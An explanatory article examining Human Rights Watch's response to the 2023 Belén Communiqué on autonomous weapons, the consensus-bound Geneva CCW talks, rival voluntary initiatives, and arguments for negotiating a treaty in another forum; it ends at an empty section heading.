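# Human Rights Watch and the 2023 Belén Communiqué on autonomous weapons

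## The stalled Geneva talks and the Belén conference, 2012 to February 2023

On 24 February 2023, at the end of a two-day conference in Costa Rica, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, a joint statement on autonomous weapons. They called on states to urgently negotiate a legally binding international instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to an existing one. Human Rights Watch (HRW), a non-governmental organisation based in New York, had campaigned for such a treaty for a decade. It welcomed the statement and used it to argue that states should negotiate outside Geneva, where talks had stalled.

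There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". The conference president told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and HRW called it "disappointing".

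### The weapons and the campaign against them

HRW defines an autonomous weapons system as one that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human inputs. Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a notice published before the Costa Rican meeting, explains that whoever activates such a weapon does not know exactly which people or objects it will hit, or precisely where and when, because what the sensors detect in the field sets off the attack. With an ordinary armed drone, a person at a screen picks the target.

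Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how it is operated. The KUB-BLA, a small Russian drone that searches for a target and then explodes into it, can take directions from an operator over a video link or, reportedly, from an onboard guidance system. *The story so far*, a timeline kept by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counts the drone as autonomous only when the onboard system guides it and it attacks without human approval. The timeline also cites a UN report on Libya, where drones had attacked targets without needing a data connection to their operator. So by 2023 autonomous weapons were no longer hypothetical, though states had not agreed on a definition of them and still have not.

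Most of the argument is about "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands a weapon's use of force well enough, and has enough power over it, to judge that use and be accountable for it. How much understanding and power this requires is disputed.

HRW and other organisations formed the Stop Killer Robots coalition in 2012. The coalition gives its starting year as 2013, when it launched publicly, as in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It had more than 200 member organisations in 70 countries by the time of the Belén conference.

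Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham did most of HRW's work on the communiqué. Docherty is a senior researcher in HRW's arms division and also teaches law at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. Wareham was the division's advocacy director. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is the text of a statement Docherty later gave in the Geneva talks, on 1 September 2026.

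### How one state can stop the Geneva talks

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols, each on a kind of weapon; Protocol III, for instance, covers incendiary weapons. A new agreement on autonomous weapons under the CCW would most naturally be another protocol. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014, first in informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of government delegations.

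The GGE cannot negotiate a treaty without a mandate from the states parties. It meets for a few days a year (in 2019, five in March and two in August) and produces a report. The states parties then decide, at their annual meeting or at the Review Conference they normally hold every five years, what the group may do next and how many days it will meet.

The talks run on consensus, so a decision passes only if no state party objects. Some governments have interpreted this rule as a "veto power", in the words of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. A single state can block the wording of the GGE's report, the recommendations in it, and later the mandate. Because the usual fallback is another round of talks, a state loses little by refusing. In a March 2023 Just Security article, *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Docherty and Wareham named India,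 Russia and the United States as the most consistent opponents of a binding instrument. They wrote that the last substantive agreement in the CCW was a set of guiding principles in 2019.

The Review Conference of December 2021 was the obvious opportunity to change this. But at the GGE's last meeting that year, a few states used the consensus rule to block any move towards regulation, and the GGE sent the conference a report without recommendations. The conference ended on 17 December without a negotiating mandate. States agreed instead that the GGE should "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022, if funding was available.

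Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for the stalled talks. This is a campaigner's judgment, and the evidence in the release is uneven. It describes a US counter-proposal for two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support, but gives no similar detail on what India or Israel did. Stop Killer Robots named only Russia and the United States.

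HRW also wrote that the four had frustrated "a majority of countries". The release lists 40 countries that had called for new law on autonomous weapons, including China, which had called for a ban on use only. Forty is well under half of the CCW's membership, so the majority depends on dozens more that had backed the goal only through regional groups or the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 mostly developing states. A government can let such a bloc statement pass without giving the subject much thought. Fifteen of the 40 were Latin American, and Cuba was the only Caribbean island among them.

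The ten days of talks in 2022 achieved little. The March session got stuck on procedure as Russia blocked progress. In July ten states, half of them Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay), proposed a roadmap towards a binding instrument under the CCW, but the session's report contained no prohibitions or regulations. The formal session of the annual meeting in November ran out of time without agreement. Delegates continued informally, and Russia insisted that civil society groups leave the room.

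There was a little progress outside Geneva. In October 2022, an Austrian diplomat read a joint statement at the UN General Assembly on behalf of 70 states that wanted internationally agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons, including a mix of prohibitions and regulations. It was the largest cross-regional statement on the subject up to then. No state could veto it, but it did not start negotiations.

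### The conference of 23 and 24 February 2023

Costa Rica has no army and emphasises this in its diplomacy. In 2021 three of its ministries and the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation, launched a national campaign called "For a country free of autonomous weapons". The government and FUNPADEM then organised the 2023 conference, the first regional intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons.

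Shortly before the Belén conference, 68 members of Stop Killer Robots from 29 countries met in San José. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) recounts that Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, told their closing session, "We cannot wait any longer". The United States and the Netherlands had each issued a non-binding statement on military AI a week before the conference.

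Delegations came from nearly every country in the region, along with UN agencies, academics and campaigners. Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers, but the communiqué was the region's own document. The observer states included Russia and the United States, two of the four governments that HRW blamed for the failure of 2021. The other observer states were Japan, the Philippines, New Zealand, Nigeria, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, France, Belgium and Austria.

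In a video message on the conference's first day, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that nine years of attempts had produced no regulatory framework, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*. Docherty also spoke, as part of an expert panel.

The most specific appeal came from Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and strictly constrain the rest. She also reminded the delegates that many of their governments had played an essential part in the nuclear ban treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty, and had helped stop a weaker standard in the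 CCW from undercutting the ban on cluster munitions. The last example suited this audience because the cluster munitions ban itself came from a process outside the CCW.

Sources differ on how many states endorsed the communiqué. HRW wrote "more than 30", as did Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). Stop Killer Robots and The Tico Times give 33, as did Spoljaric Egger in a later speech reposted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. These figures are compatible, but 33 is also the number of independent states in Latin America and the Caribbean, and not all of them attended. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) lists 29 regional participants, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

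Most likely, 29 states of the region attended and 33 endorsed the communiqué, though someone may have counted the region's states rather than the endorsements. If the attendance list is complete, even "more than 30" endorsements must include at least two from absent governments, so it would not be odd if all four absent governments endorsed. Nicaragua, one of the four, had been on HRW's list of supporters since 2021. If 33 states did endorse, eighteen of them had not been on that 2021 list, and most of the eighteen are Caribbean.

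Many accounts put the conference in San José. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* places it in La Ribera de Belén, in Heredia province, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength* places it "outside San José". These all refer to the same location on the edge of the capital, and the communiqué is named after Belén. The campaigners' earlier meeting took place in San José itself.

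### What the governments agreed

The communiqué has a preamble and a short set of commitments. Docherty and Wareham, writing as advocates, quoted its strongest lines in their Just Security article. The Costa Rica News covered the document almost point by point, including its more cautious passages.

In the preamble, the governments observe that new technologies raise questions about "the role of humans in warfare". They call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", both to prevent the further dehumanisation of war and to ensure "individual accountability and state responsibility". If a commander launches a weapon without knowing what it will strike, it is hard to say that the commander chose the victim, and so hard to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing. State responsibility is separate, because a state can owe reparation for what its forces do even when no court could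 convict an individual.

The governments cite the UN Charter, human rights law, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties on the laws of war. Under the 1977 version, where no treaty covers a case, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause is an obvious one to cite.

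It is less clear how far the Martens Clause alone restricts autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) reads it as a legal obligation to take ethical concerns into account, and argues that machines fail the test of humanity because they cannot feel the compassion that moves people to spare others. Elsewhere, Human Rights Watch claims more modestly that the clause "at a minimum" supplies factors for states to weigh when they assess a new weapon. Neither reading establishes which weapons are unlawful. The governments in Belén did not rest their case on the clause, and wrote that the world must respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". Docherty and Wareham took this as an admission that existing law has limits, which seems right, because a government that thought current law sufficient would have had no reason to ask for a new instrument.

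The governments' main commitment was to work together for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" with "prohibitions and regulations" on autonomy in weapons systems. This wording implies a two-tier treaty that would ban some systems and set conditions on the use of others. The governments also promised to develop common positions, continue their discussions with each other, and keep working with civil society, academia and international organisations.

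The governments did not say in the communiqué where the negotiation should happen. They promised further regional talks, which might lead to recommendations that they could promote in the CCW and "other multilateral fora", a phrase campaigners emphasized. Amnesty International welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums", which overstates what was agreed. The preamble also recalls a draft Protocol VI, presented by a group of states, that would be part of the CCW. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), from Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, is more accurate. It acknowledges that the communiqué has no "specific roadmap", and values it for normalizing political work outside the CCW and involving Caribbean states that have no seat there. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago did speak in favour of other venues at the conference, notably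 the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council, but the agreed text includes nothing so specific.

Neither the passages that HRW quoted nor The Costa Rica News' account gives a date for starting or finishing the talks. The only indication of when they should begin is the word "urgent".

The communiqué also doesn't define what the treaty should ban. Spoljaric Egger had asked the delegates for two particular prohibitions, but they endorsed prohibitions in general. *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*, by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, took the word "prohibitions" as "suggesting" that the signatories wanted to outlaw systems that target humans. Some surely did. But the general wording probably made it easier for so many governments to agree in two days, and it left each free to endorse the communiqué and later oppose a ban on any particular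 weapon.

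## What Human Rights Watch said about the communiqué, February and March 2023

HRW wanted a more specific treaty than the one the governments called for. Docherty described it to the delegates in Belén before their governments adopted the communiqué, trying to influence what they would ask for. HRW posted the text of the speech on 8 March, after the adoption.

Human Rights Watch reacted to the communiqué itself in three other texts. In a dispatch for the general public on 3 March, it called the communiqué a "bold move" that put the region "in the lead", and said the pressure was now on other regions. *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Wareham delivered on 6 March to delegations in Geneva, including those that opposed a treaty, called the communiqué "significantly stronger" than two other recent statements on military AI. Docherty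 and Wareham made the same comparison in their March article for Just Security, a website on law and security policy.

### Docherty's argument to the delegates

In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty focused on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. One weapon can do both, but Docherty had different reasons for objecting to each.

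The case against weapons that target people starts from the argument that a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth, so letting it decide who dies strips the victim of dignity. The machine also has to reduce people to data before it can select them, which Docherty called dehumanising. She quoted Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

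Docherty also warned of discrimination. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to attack using a "target profile", such as a certain weight or heat signature. Docherty expected even seemingly neutral criteria to reproduce the biases of programmers and of society, as AI has done in other fields. Someone could also deliberately write a discriminatory profile, based for example on skin colour, or on beards as a sign of young men of military age. Dignity and non-discrimination are principles of human rights law, so Docherty considered these weapons legally as well as morally unacceptable.

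The discrimination argument is a weaker reason for a total ban than the dignity argument, because better data and testing could reduce bias, but no gain in accuracy would satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never choose a human victim.

Docherty's objection to weapons without meaningful human control relies more on the rules for using force. In war, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Soldiers can use tone of voice and facial expressions to do this, but Docherty thought a machine might not understand such cues. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. The test is what a reasonable commander would decide, drawing on experience, ethics and common sense. Docherty argued that nobody can program a machine for every situation, so it would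 have trouble with proportionality even if it could tell civilians from combatants.

Police forces might use autonomous weapons too. Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. An officer can sometimes talk to a person who seems threatening and calm the situation. Docherty said that a machine could not do this, and that people would be less likely to surrender to one.

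Victims of serious violations have a right to a remedy, which includes holding individuals to account. It would be legally difficult, and arguably unfair, to convict an operator for something they could not predict or control. Victims who sued the manufacturer would also face obstacles.

Docherty's point about facial expressions was partly a prediction about technology, and AI has improved a great deal since 2023. The accountability argument has held up better, because even a very capable machine can act in ways its operator didn't expect.

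### HRW's treaty and the communiqué

Docherty proposed a treaty with three main parts:

- a ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons systems that target people;
- a ban on developing, producing and using systems that inherently lack meaningful human control;
- positive obligations, meaning things that states must do, to ensure that nobody uses any other autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control.

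Under this proposal, a drone that selects and attacks people would be illegal even if its operator understood it perfectly. A drone that attacks only radar stations would also be illegal if its design made meaningful control impossible. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles could remain legal if the crew kept it under control. Docherty did not discuss the harder case of a weapon that targets tanks, which usually have people inside.

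Docherty divided meaningful human control into three components. The decision-making component includes the ability to understand how the system works. The technological component includes predictability and reliability. The operational component consists mainly of limits on where and for how long the system operates. Docherty said the list might not be complete. She gave no thresholds, so negotiators would have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, or whether an hour of unsupervised operation is too long.

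Human Rights Watch (2021) had asked for the ban on systems that target people and for the positive obligations two years before the Belén conference, and it called for both bans again in 2025.

The governments in Belén endorsed the same general structure, but unlike Docherty they did not say which weapons to ban or what counts as meaningful human control. According to The Costa Rica News, they wrote that a full assessment of the weapons' implications requires a "holistic understanding" of how autonomy affects human control. This suggests they thought the assessment was unfinished. Their stated concern was the role of humans in warfare, whereas HRW also wanted to stop machines from using force in policing and border control.

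These differences are easy to miss in HRW's reactions. Wareham did not claim that the governments had endorsed both bans, but a listener might have assumed so, because Wareham went straight from praising the communiqué to explaining what "such an international treaty" should prohibit. For the ban on targeting people, Wareham cited working papers from Austria and the State of Palestine. In the Just Security article, Docherty and Wareham attributed the bans to Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and "many States".

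Many governments had not adopted the ban on targeting people. On 20 February, four days before the communiqué, Stop Killer Robots complained that states' proposals did not sufficiently include it, according to *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (Varella, 2023). The coalition said most delegations did accept that certain weapons should be illegal.

HRW was also inconsistent about what an autonomous weapon is. Docherty and Wareham both used the definition based on sensor processing, but HRW's dispatch described autonomous weapons systems as "weapons that operate without meaningful human control". Under that definition, Docherty's ban on uncontrolled systems would cover every autonomous weapon, leaving nothing to regulate. The dispatch was for the general public, so this may be a simplification, but a two-tier treaty would need the sensor-based definition.

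### Why HRW called the communiqué stronger

Wareham was comparing the communiqué with two texts of 16 February 2023. The United States had proposed a political declaration, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" at the end of a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which it had organised with South Korea.

The US declaration was a set of voluntary guidelines. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, counts twelve sets of practices in it, including rigorous testing, steps to minimise unintended bias, and the use of AI in line with existing law. The governments that endorsed the Dutch call promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to develop national frameworks. Wareham objected that neither initiative sought new law. Both accepted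 that states would keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons as long as they complied with existing law, processes and ethical principles.

The communiqué was also only a joint statement, so it was no more binding than the Dutch call or the US declaration. HRW was right that its signatories asked for something stronger, but it had weaker backing. No major military power supported it, while fifty-seven governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the Dutch call. Wareham counted the US declaration as a "joint statement" even though it had no announced endorsers for months.

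The three texts also differ in subject. Steene and Jenks (2023), who both worked for the Pentagon, explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers all military AI, including payroll and recruitment. Steene had helped to develop the declaration. General guidelines make more sense for a text of that scope, since nobody would want to ban AI in payroll. But the declaration also covers weapons, and Varella points out that it did not recognise that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited, although the United States was willing to discuss prohibitions in the GGE.

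HRW had already criticized the US declaration before the Belén conference. On the day the declaration appeared, Gizmodo quoted Wareham as saying that this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations". Other critics were milder. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) describes the plan as a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks.

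### The case for voluntary rules

The US government argued that the technology was changing too fast for fixed rules. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Associated Press (2023) that the United States wanted "strong norms of responsible behavior" that took account of how military uses of AI would change. At the summit she described the US approach as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should pursue the benefits of AI while keeping its use safe and lawful. The governments that endorsed the Dutch call took a similar view, warning that adopting AI too late could put an armed force at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm.

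The point about changing technology is a good reason not to write a treaty around particular devices. It is a weaker objection to HRW's proposal, because the proposal's criteria are whether a weapon targets people and whether a human controls it, and those will still make sense when the hardware is different.

*Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023) reports that Canada made a more modest case in Geneva in March 2023. The Canadian delegation said that voluntary guidelines did not rule out a treaty, which could follow once states had agreed on definitions. Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, replied that certain states had deliberately dragged out the search for definitions to prevent a treaty. Wareham similarly objected that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something".

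Some supporters of a treaty were less strict. At the Belén conference, the Philippine delegation said it was open to voluntary norms only if they helped bring binding rules closer, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, describes the US declaration as a possible practical path towards a binding agreement.

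That has not happened so far. In November 2023 the United States released a revised declaration, which was still voluntary but had ten measures instead of twelve and omitted the earlier provisions on nuclear weapons. Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that the number of endorsing states rose from 32 at the start of that month to 47. CNAS (2024) lists the Dominican Republic, which had attended the Belén conference, among the new signatories, so at least one government in the region saw no conflict between the two approaches.

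The Dutch initiative became a series of summits and then lost support. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that more than 60 states endorsed the text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. The third summit, in Spain in February 2026, drew 85 states, but by the end of that month only 40 had endorsed its text, and neither the United States nor China had done so. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) attributes some of the reluctance to tensions between the United States and its European allies. The summits' own expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the states left this out.

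### Binding rules and investment

Docherty argued for making the rules binding because they would promote compliance among states that joined the treaty and could also influence states and armed groups outside it by stigmatising the worst weapons. Docherty cited "experience" for the second claim but gave no example in the speech.

The landmine ban provides mixed evidence for Docherty's claim. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records a debate on 1 November 2023 in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. India, which has not joined the ban, said it supported the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, did not export them, and regularly observed the treaty's meetings. Cuba, which has not joined either, said it could not give up using mines while US hostility continued. India did not attribute its export policy to the treaty, so this is at best weak support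 for the claim.

A better argument for new law comes from what its opponents said in Geneva. Israel's delegation told the GGE in March 2023 that international humanitarian law does not require human control over weapons. If that is correct, states that consider such control essential need a new rule to require it. The Palestinian delegation made the related point that almost every delegation had called predictability and traceability important, but existing law does not mention them because its drafters never had to deal with autonomy.

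HRW's most speculative claim was that the US and Dutch initiatives "could facilitate even greater investments" in autonomous weapons. HRW did not explain how, but presumably a government that has endorsed a list of good practices can more easily persuade its parliament and public that its weapons programmes are responsible. The initiatives' aims fit this reading. According to the American Journal of International Law article, the US approach is meant to "facilitate, not prohibit" military AI, and the Dutch call's warning about adopting AI too late is a reason to spend money.

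But the two statements seem unlikely to have been an important cause of investment. Docherty and Wareham listed ten countries that were already investing heavily in military AI and related technologies for autonomous weapons. Of the ten, India and Israel did not endorse the Dutch call, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Competition with other armed forces is a more obvious motive. The United States and China refused to endorse even a voluntary text in 2026, which also suggests that they did not need one to justify their programmes. The testing and senior-level review in the US declaration would, if anything, make some weapons slower and more expensive to develop. HRW was right that the initiatives permitted investment, but it offered no evidence that they increased it.

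### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Some governments argue that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians. Russia's delegate, Belousov, told the disarmament committee on 1 November 2023 that such weapons could be more efficient than human operators "by reducing the likelihood of error", and that they reduce the risks of "the human factor". Belousov said existing law was sufficient and Russia opposed any binding instrument. The United States and Japan had also argued in Geneva that autonomy could improve compliance with the law, and Japan expected faster data processing to make targeting more accurate.

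The argument is a serious one, because soldiers do kill civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion or poor information. Human Rights Watch (2020) objected that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths, and that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines is "a step too far". Both objections would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

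Neither side gave figures, such as error rates. Belousov referred to presentations in the GGE with "concrete examples", and Docherty based her argument on abilities that machines lack. Even a low error rate in one setting would prove little about another. A system that reliably recognises tanks in a desert may do badly in a city, where it has to judge whether a person is surrendering.

Some of the claimed benefits do not require autonomous weapons. Mallory Stewart, a US official, said in May 2023 that AI analysis of data could help commanders avoid unintended attacks and reduce civilian casualties. Armed forces could use AI this way and still have a person choose each target, which HRW's proposed treaty would allow.

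The hard case is a weapon that kills fewer civilians only because no human is involved, for instance because it can wait to be sure of a target when a frightened soldier would shoot. HRW would still want it banned if it targeted people. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die would probably want to allow it. Better test results would not settle the disagreement.

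## The case for negotiating outside the Geneva forum, November 2022 to May 2023

HRW wanted states to negotiate the treaty outside the CCW. It set out its reasons in *An Agenda for Action* (Human Rights Watch, 2022), a 40-page report that Docherty wrote with students at Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic. The report argues that the CCW is very unlikely to produce a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and that the states that want one should start without the states that don't. HRW published it on 10 November 2022, three months before the Belén conference, and made the same case to the CCW's annual meeting six days later (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

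### Why leave, and where to go

The consensus rule was HRW's main complaint, but the report describes other faults too. CCW members had no common purpose. Most wanted a binding instrument, a few military powers preferred voluntary guidelines, and Russia opposed any new rules. They also had no deadline, so a state could block a decision without consequence. Campaigners could not count on being heard. In July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation as it commented on the group's draft report, though the chair let it continue.

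The March 2022 session went worst. Russia's delegates could not get to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The dispute took up two of the five days, and delegations spent the other three in closed informal talks.

Some of this reflects the war more than the design of the CCW. HRW's account of a few obstructive powers also does not fit the United States well, which in July defended HRW's right to speak and backed a German proposal, opposed by Russia, for 20 days of talks in 2023. But others doubted the forum too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that many of the diplomats were disillusioned after the 2021 Review Conference, and that the question of whether the CCW was the right place for the subject reopened in 2022.

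HRW proposed two alternatives. One was an independent process, in which a few governments call a conference, invite others that share their aim, and write their own rules. Canada led such a process on landmines, and Norway led one on cluster munitions. The organisers could stop opponents from steering the talks. To participate fully in the final landmine negotiations, for example, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to negotiate a ban by the end of 1997. States that did not sign could only observe.

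The other option is for the UN General Assembly to vote to convene negotiations, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban in December 2016.

In all three cases the negotiators could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The landmine and cluster munitions talks never came to a vote, though HRW thinks the possibility of one made states more willing to compromise. The nuclear talks did come to a vote, and the Netherlands opposed the final text. Under a consensus rule, that one objection would have stopped the treaty.

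HRW left open whether states should negotiate independently or through the UN General Assembly. It warned that negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty, which went through the General Assembly, had shut civil society and the ICRC out of the meetings that settled the final text, and said an independent process could avoid this. HRW acknowledged that a treaty made outside the UN might seem less legitimate, but noted that the UN secretary-general has formal duties under the independently negotiated treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and that the landmine treaty had 164 members when the CCW had 126.

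HRW called both routes more "inclusive" than the CCW, which is partly true. The CCW leaves out 66 UN member states, according to Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and all of them could take part in either alternative. But an independent process that requires a commitment to join also keeps out states that oppose a treaty. HRW intended this, writing that such states could disengage and join later.

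Some governments worried privately that leaving would look like bad faith, since treaty supporters had only just submitted proposals in the CCW. HRW replied that work there could continue alongside new negotiations. It also pointed out that the CCW's 2019 guiding principles describe the convention as "an appropriate framework" for the issue, which does not rule out others.

### HRW's statements in Belén and Geneva

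Docherty ended her Belén speech by asking for a forum outside the CCW that could "aim higher, move faster, and be more inclusive". She credited the CCW with useful discussions but saw "no indications" that negotiations would be possible there.

Wareham was blunter when she addressed the CCW delegations on 6 March. She called their forum "a convenient talk shop" and said, "It is time to leave the CCW". Acheson reports that the United States, replying to the Palestinian delegation that week, said states should "trust the process".

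HRW's next statement was milder. In *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*, Docherty addressed the "at least ninety states" that by 15 May 2023 had expressed support for a binding instrument. She asked them to choose a forum that would let them achieve it "in a timely manner", and not to let the forum "dictate the form of their response". If supporters stay in a forum where every opponent must agree, they will probably get only what opponents can accept, which is a voluntary text. Docherty wanted them to decide on a treaty first and then find a forum that could deliver one. She did not mention the General Assembly or an independent process, and did not tell anyone to leave the Geneva talks.

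Many governments were not ready to negotiate outside the Geneva forum. In a joint statement dated the same day, a group of 52 states (2023) expressed "full confidence" in the GGE's chair and called on members to turn the progress of the March session into "a substantive outcome".

The Geneva forum's May 2023 meeting achieved little. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, recounts that on 19 May the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence, and agreed its report in the early hours of 20 May. The report's main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which the law already implied. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, adds that the report's few specific limits, such as restricting the types of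 target a system can attack, were only suggestions. This outcome strongly supported HRW's case for negotiating elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) urged states to turn to "multilateral structures that are capable of moving forward".

### How far the communiqué supports leaving

HRW presented its case for a new forum alongside its praise for the communiqué, but the governments in Belén had endorsed only the call for a treaty. Docherty and Wareham conceded in Just Security that the communiqué names no forum, and relied instead on its mention of "other multilateral fora" and on what Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago had said at the conference. This shows that some governments in the region would not insist on the CCW, but not that they wanted to abandon it.

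What the governments did before and after the conference fits Article 36's more cautious reading better than Amnesty International's view that they had decided to work elsewhere. Amnesty's reading would mean that they had accepted HRW's argument. Argentina and ten other states sponsored *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), the proposal for a CCW protocol that the communiqué recalls. Seven of the eleven were Latin American. Latin American states kept submitting proposals to the GGE in 2023. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a working paper from 14 states, nine of them Latin American, including Costa Rica.

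That November, nine months after HRW had urged states to negotiate outside the CCW, Costa Rica, the host of the Belén conference, was explicitly open to negotiating inside or outside it. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that Costa Rica spoke in the CCW for members that had signed the Belén Communiqué or a similar Ibero-American text, and described a protocol there as one way to reach a binding instrument. Colombia, Cuba and Guatemala also supported dealing with autonomous weapons in the CCW.

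The communiqué's list of signatories supports HRW's case more than its wording does. The ICRC noted that some of the signatories had not joined the CCW. These states had called for a treaty but could not help decide on one in Geneva unless they joined first, which is a good reason to want a wider forum.

### Whether a treaty takes "15 months or less"

Docherty and Wareham both said that like-minded states had produced strong treaties in "15 months or less", a claim that readers can check against the dates in HRW's report.

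| Treaty | Start | Adoption | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | 5 October 1996, when Canada challenged states to return and sign a ban | 18 September 1997 | About 11½ months |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007, at the first Oslo conference | 30 May 2008 | Just over 15 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 23 December 2016, when the General Assembly convened negotiations | 7 July 2017 | About 6½ months |

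The claim is very nearly right, although the cluster munitions treaty took 15 months and two days even when counted from the last day of February 2007.

Where the count starts matters more. Norway announced the cluster munitions process in late 2006, at the end of a failed CCW Review Conference, and counting from then adds about three months. The nuclear treaty took much longer to prepare. Before the six and a half months began, governments held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and then a General Assembly working group recommended a treaty. Counted from the first conference, the work took about four years.

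HRW could reply that the CCW talks since 2014 had, to some extent, done the same job for autonomous weapons. By 2022 most members supported a mix of prohibitions and regulations. But fifteen months still looks optimistic, because negotiators would have to agree on which systems count and how much human control is enough, while the landmine negotiators were banning a familiar object.

HRW studied three processes that produced treaties and none that failed, so its evidence shows that states can negotiate treaties quickly outside the established forums, but not how often such attempts succeed.

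The move came later than in the earlier campaigns. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed Review Conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two, in 2016 and 2021. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* partly attributes the delay to the pandemic.

The speed also had a drawback. The nuclear treaty needed only about four weeks of formal sessions, which HRW acknowledges was enough because the participating delegations mostly agreed on the goal, but the nuclear-armed states had stayed away.

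### A treaty without the main military powers

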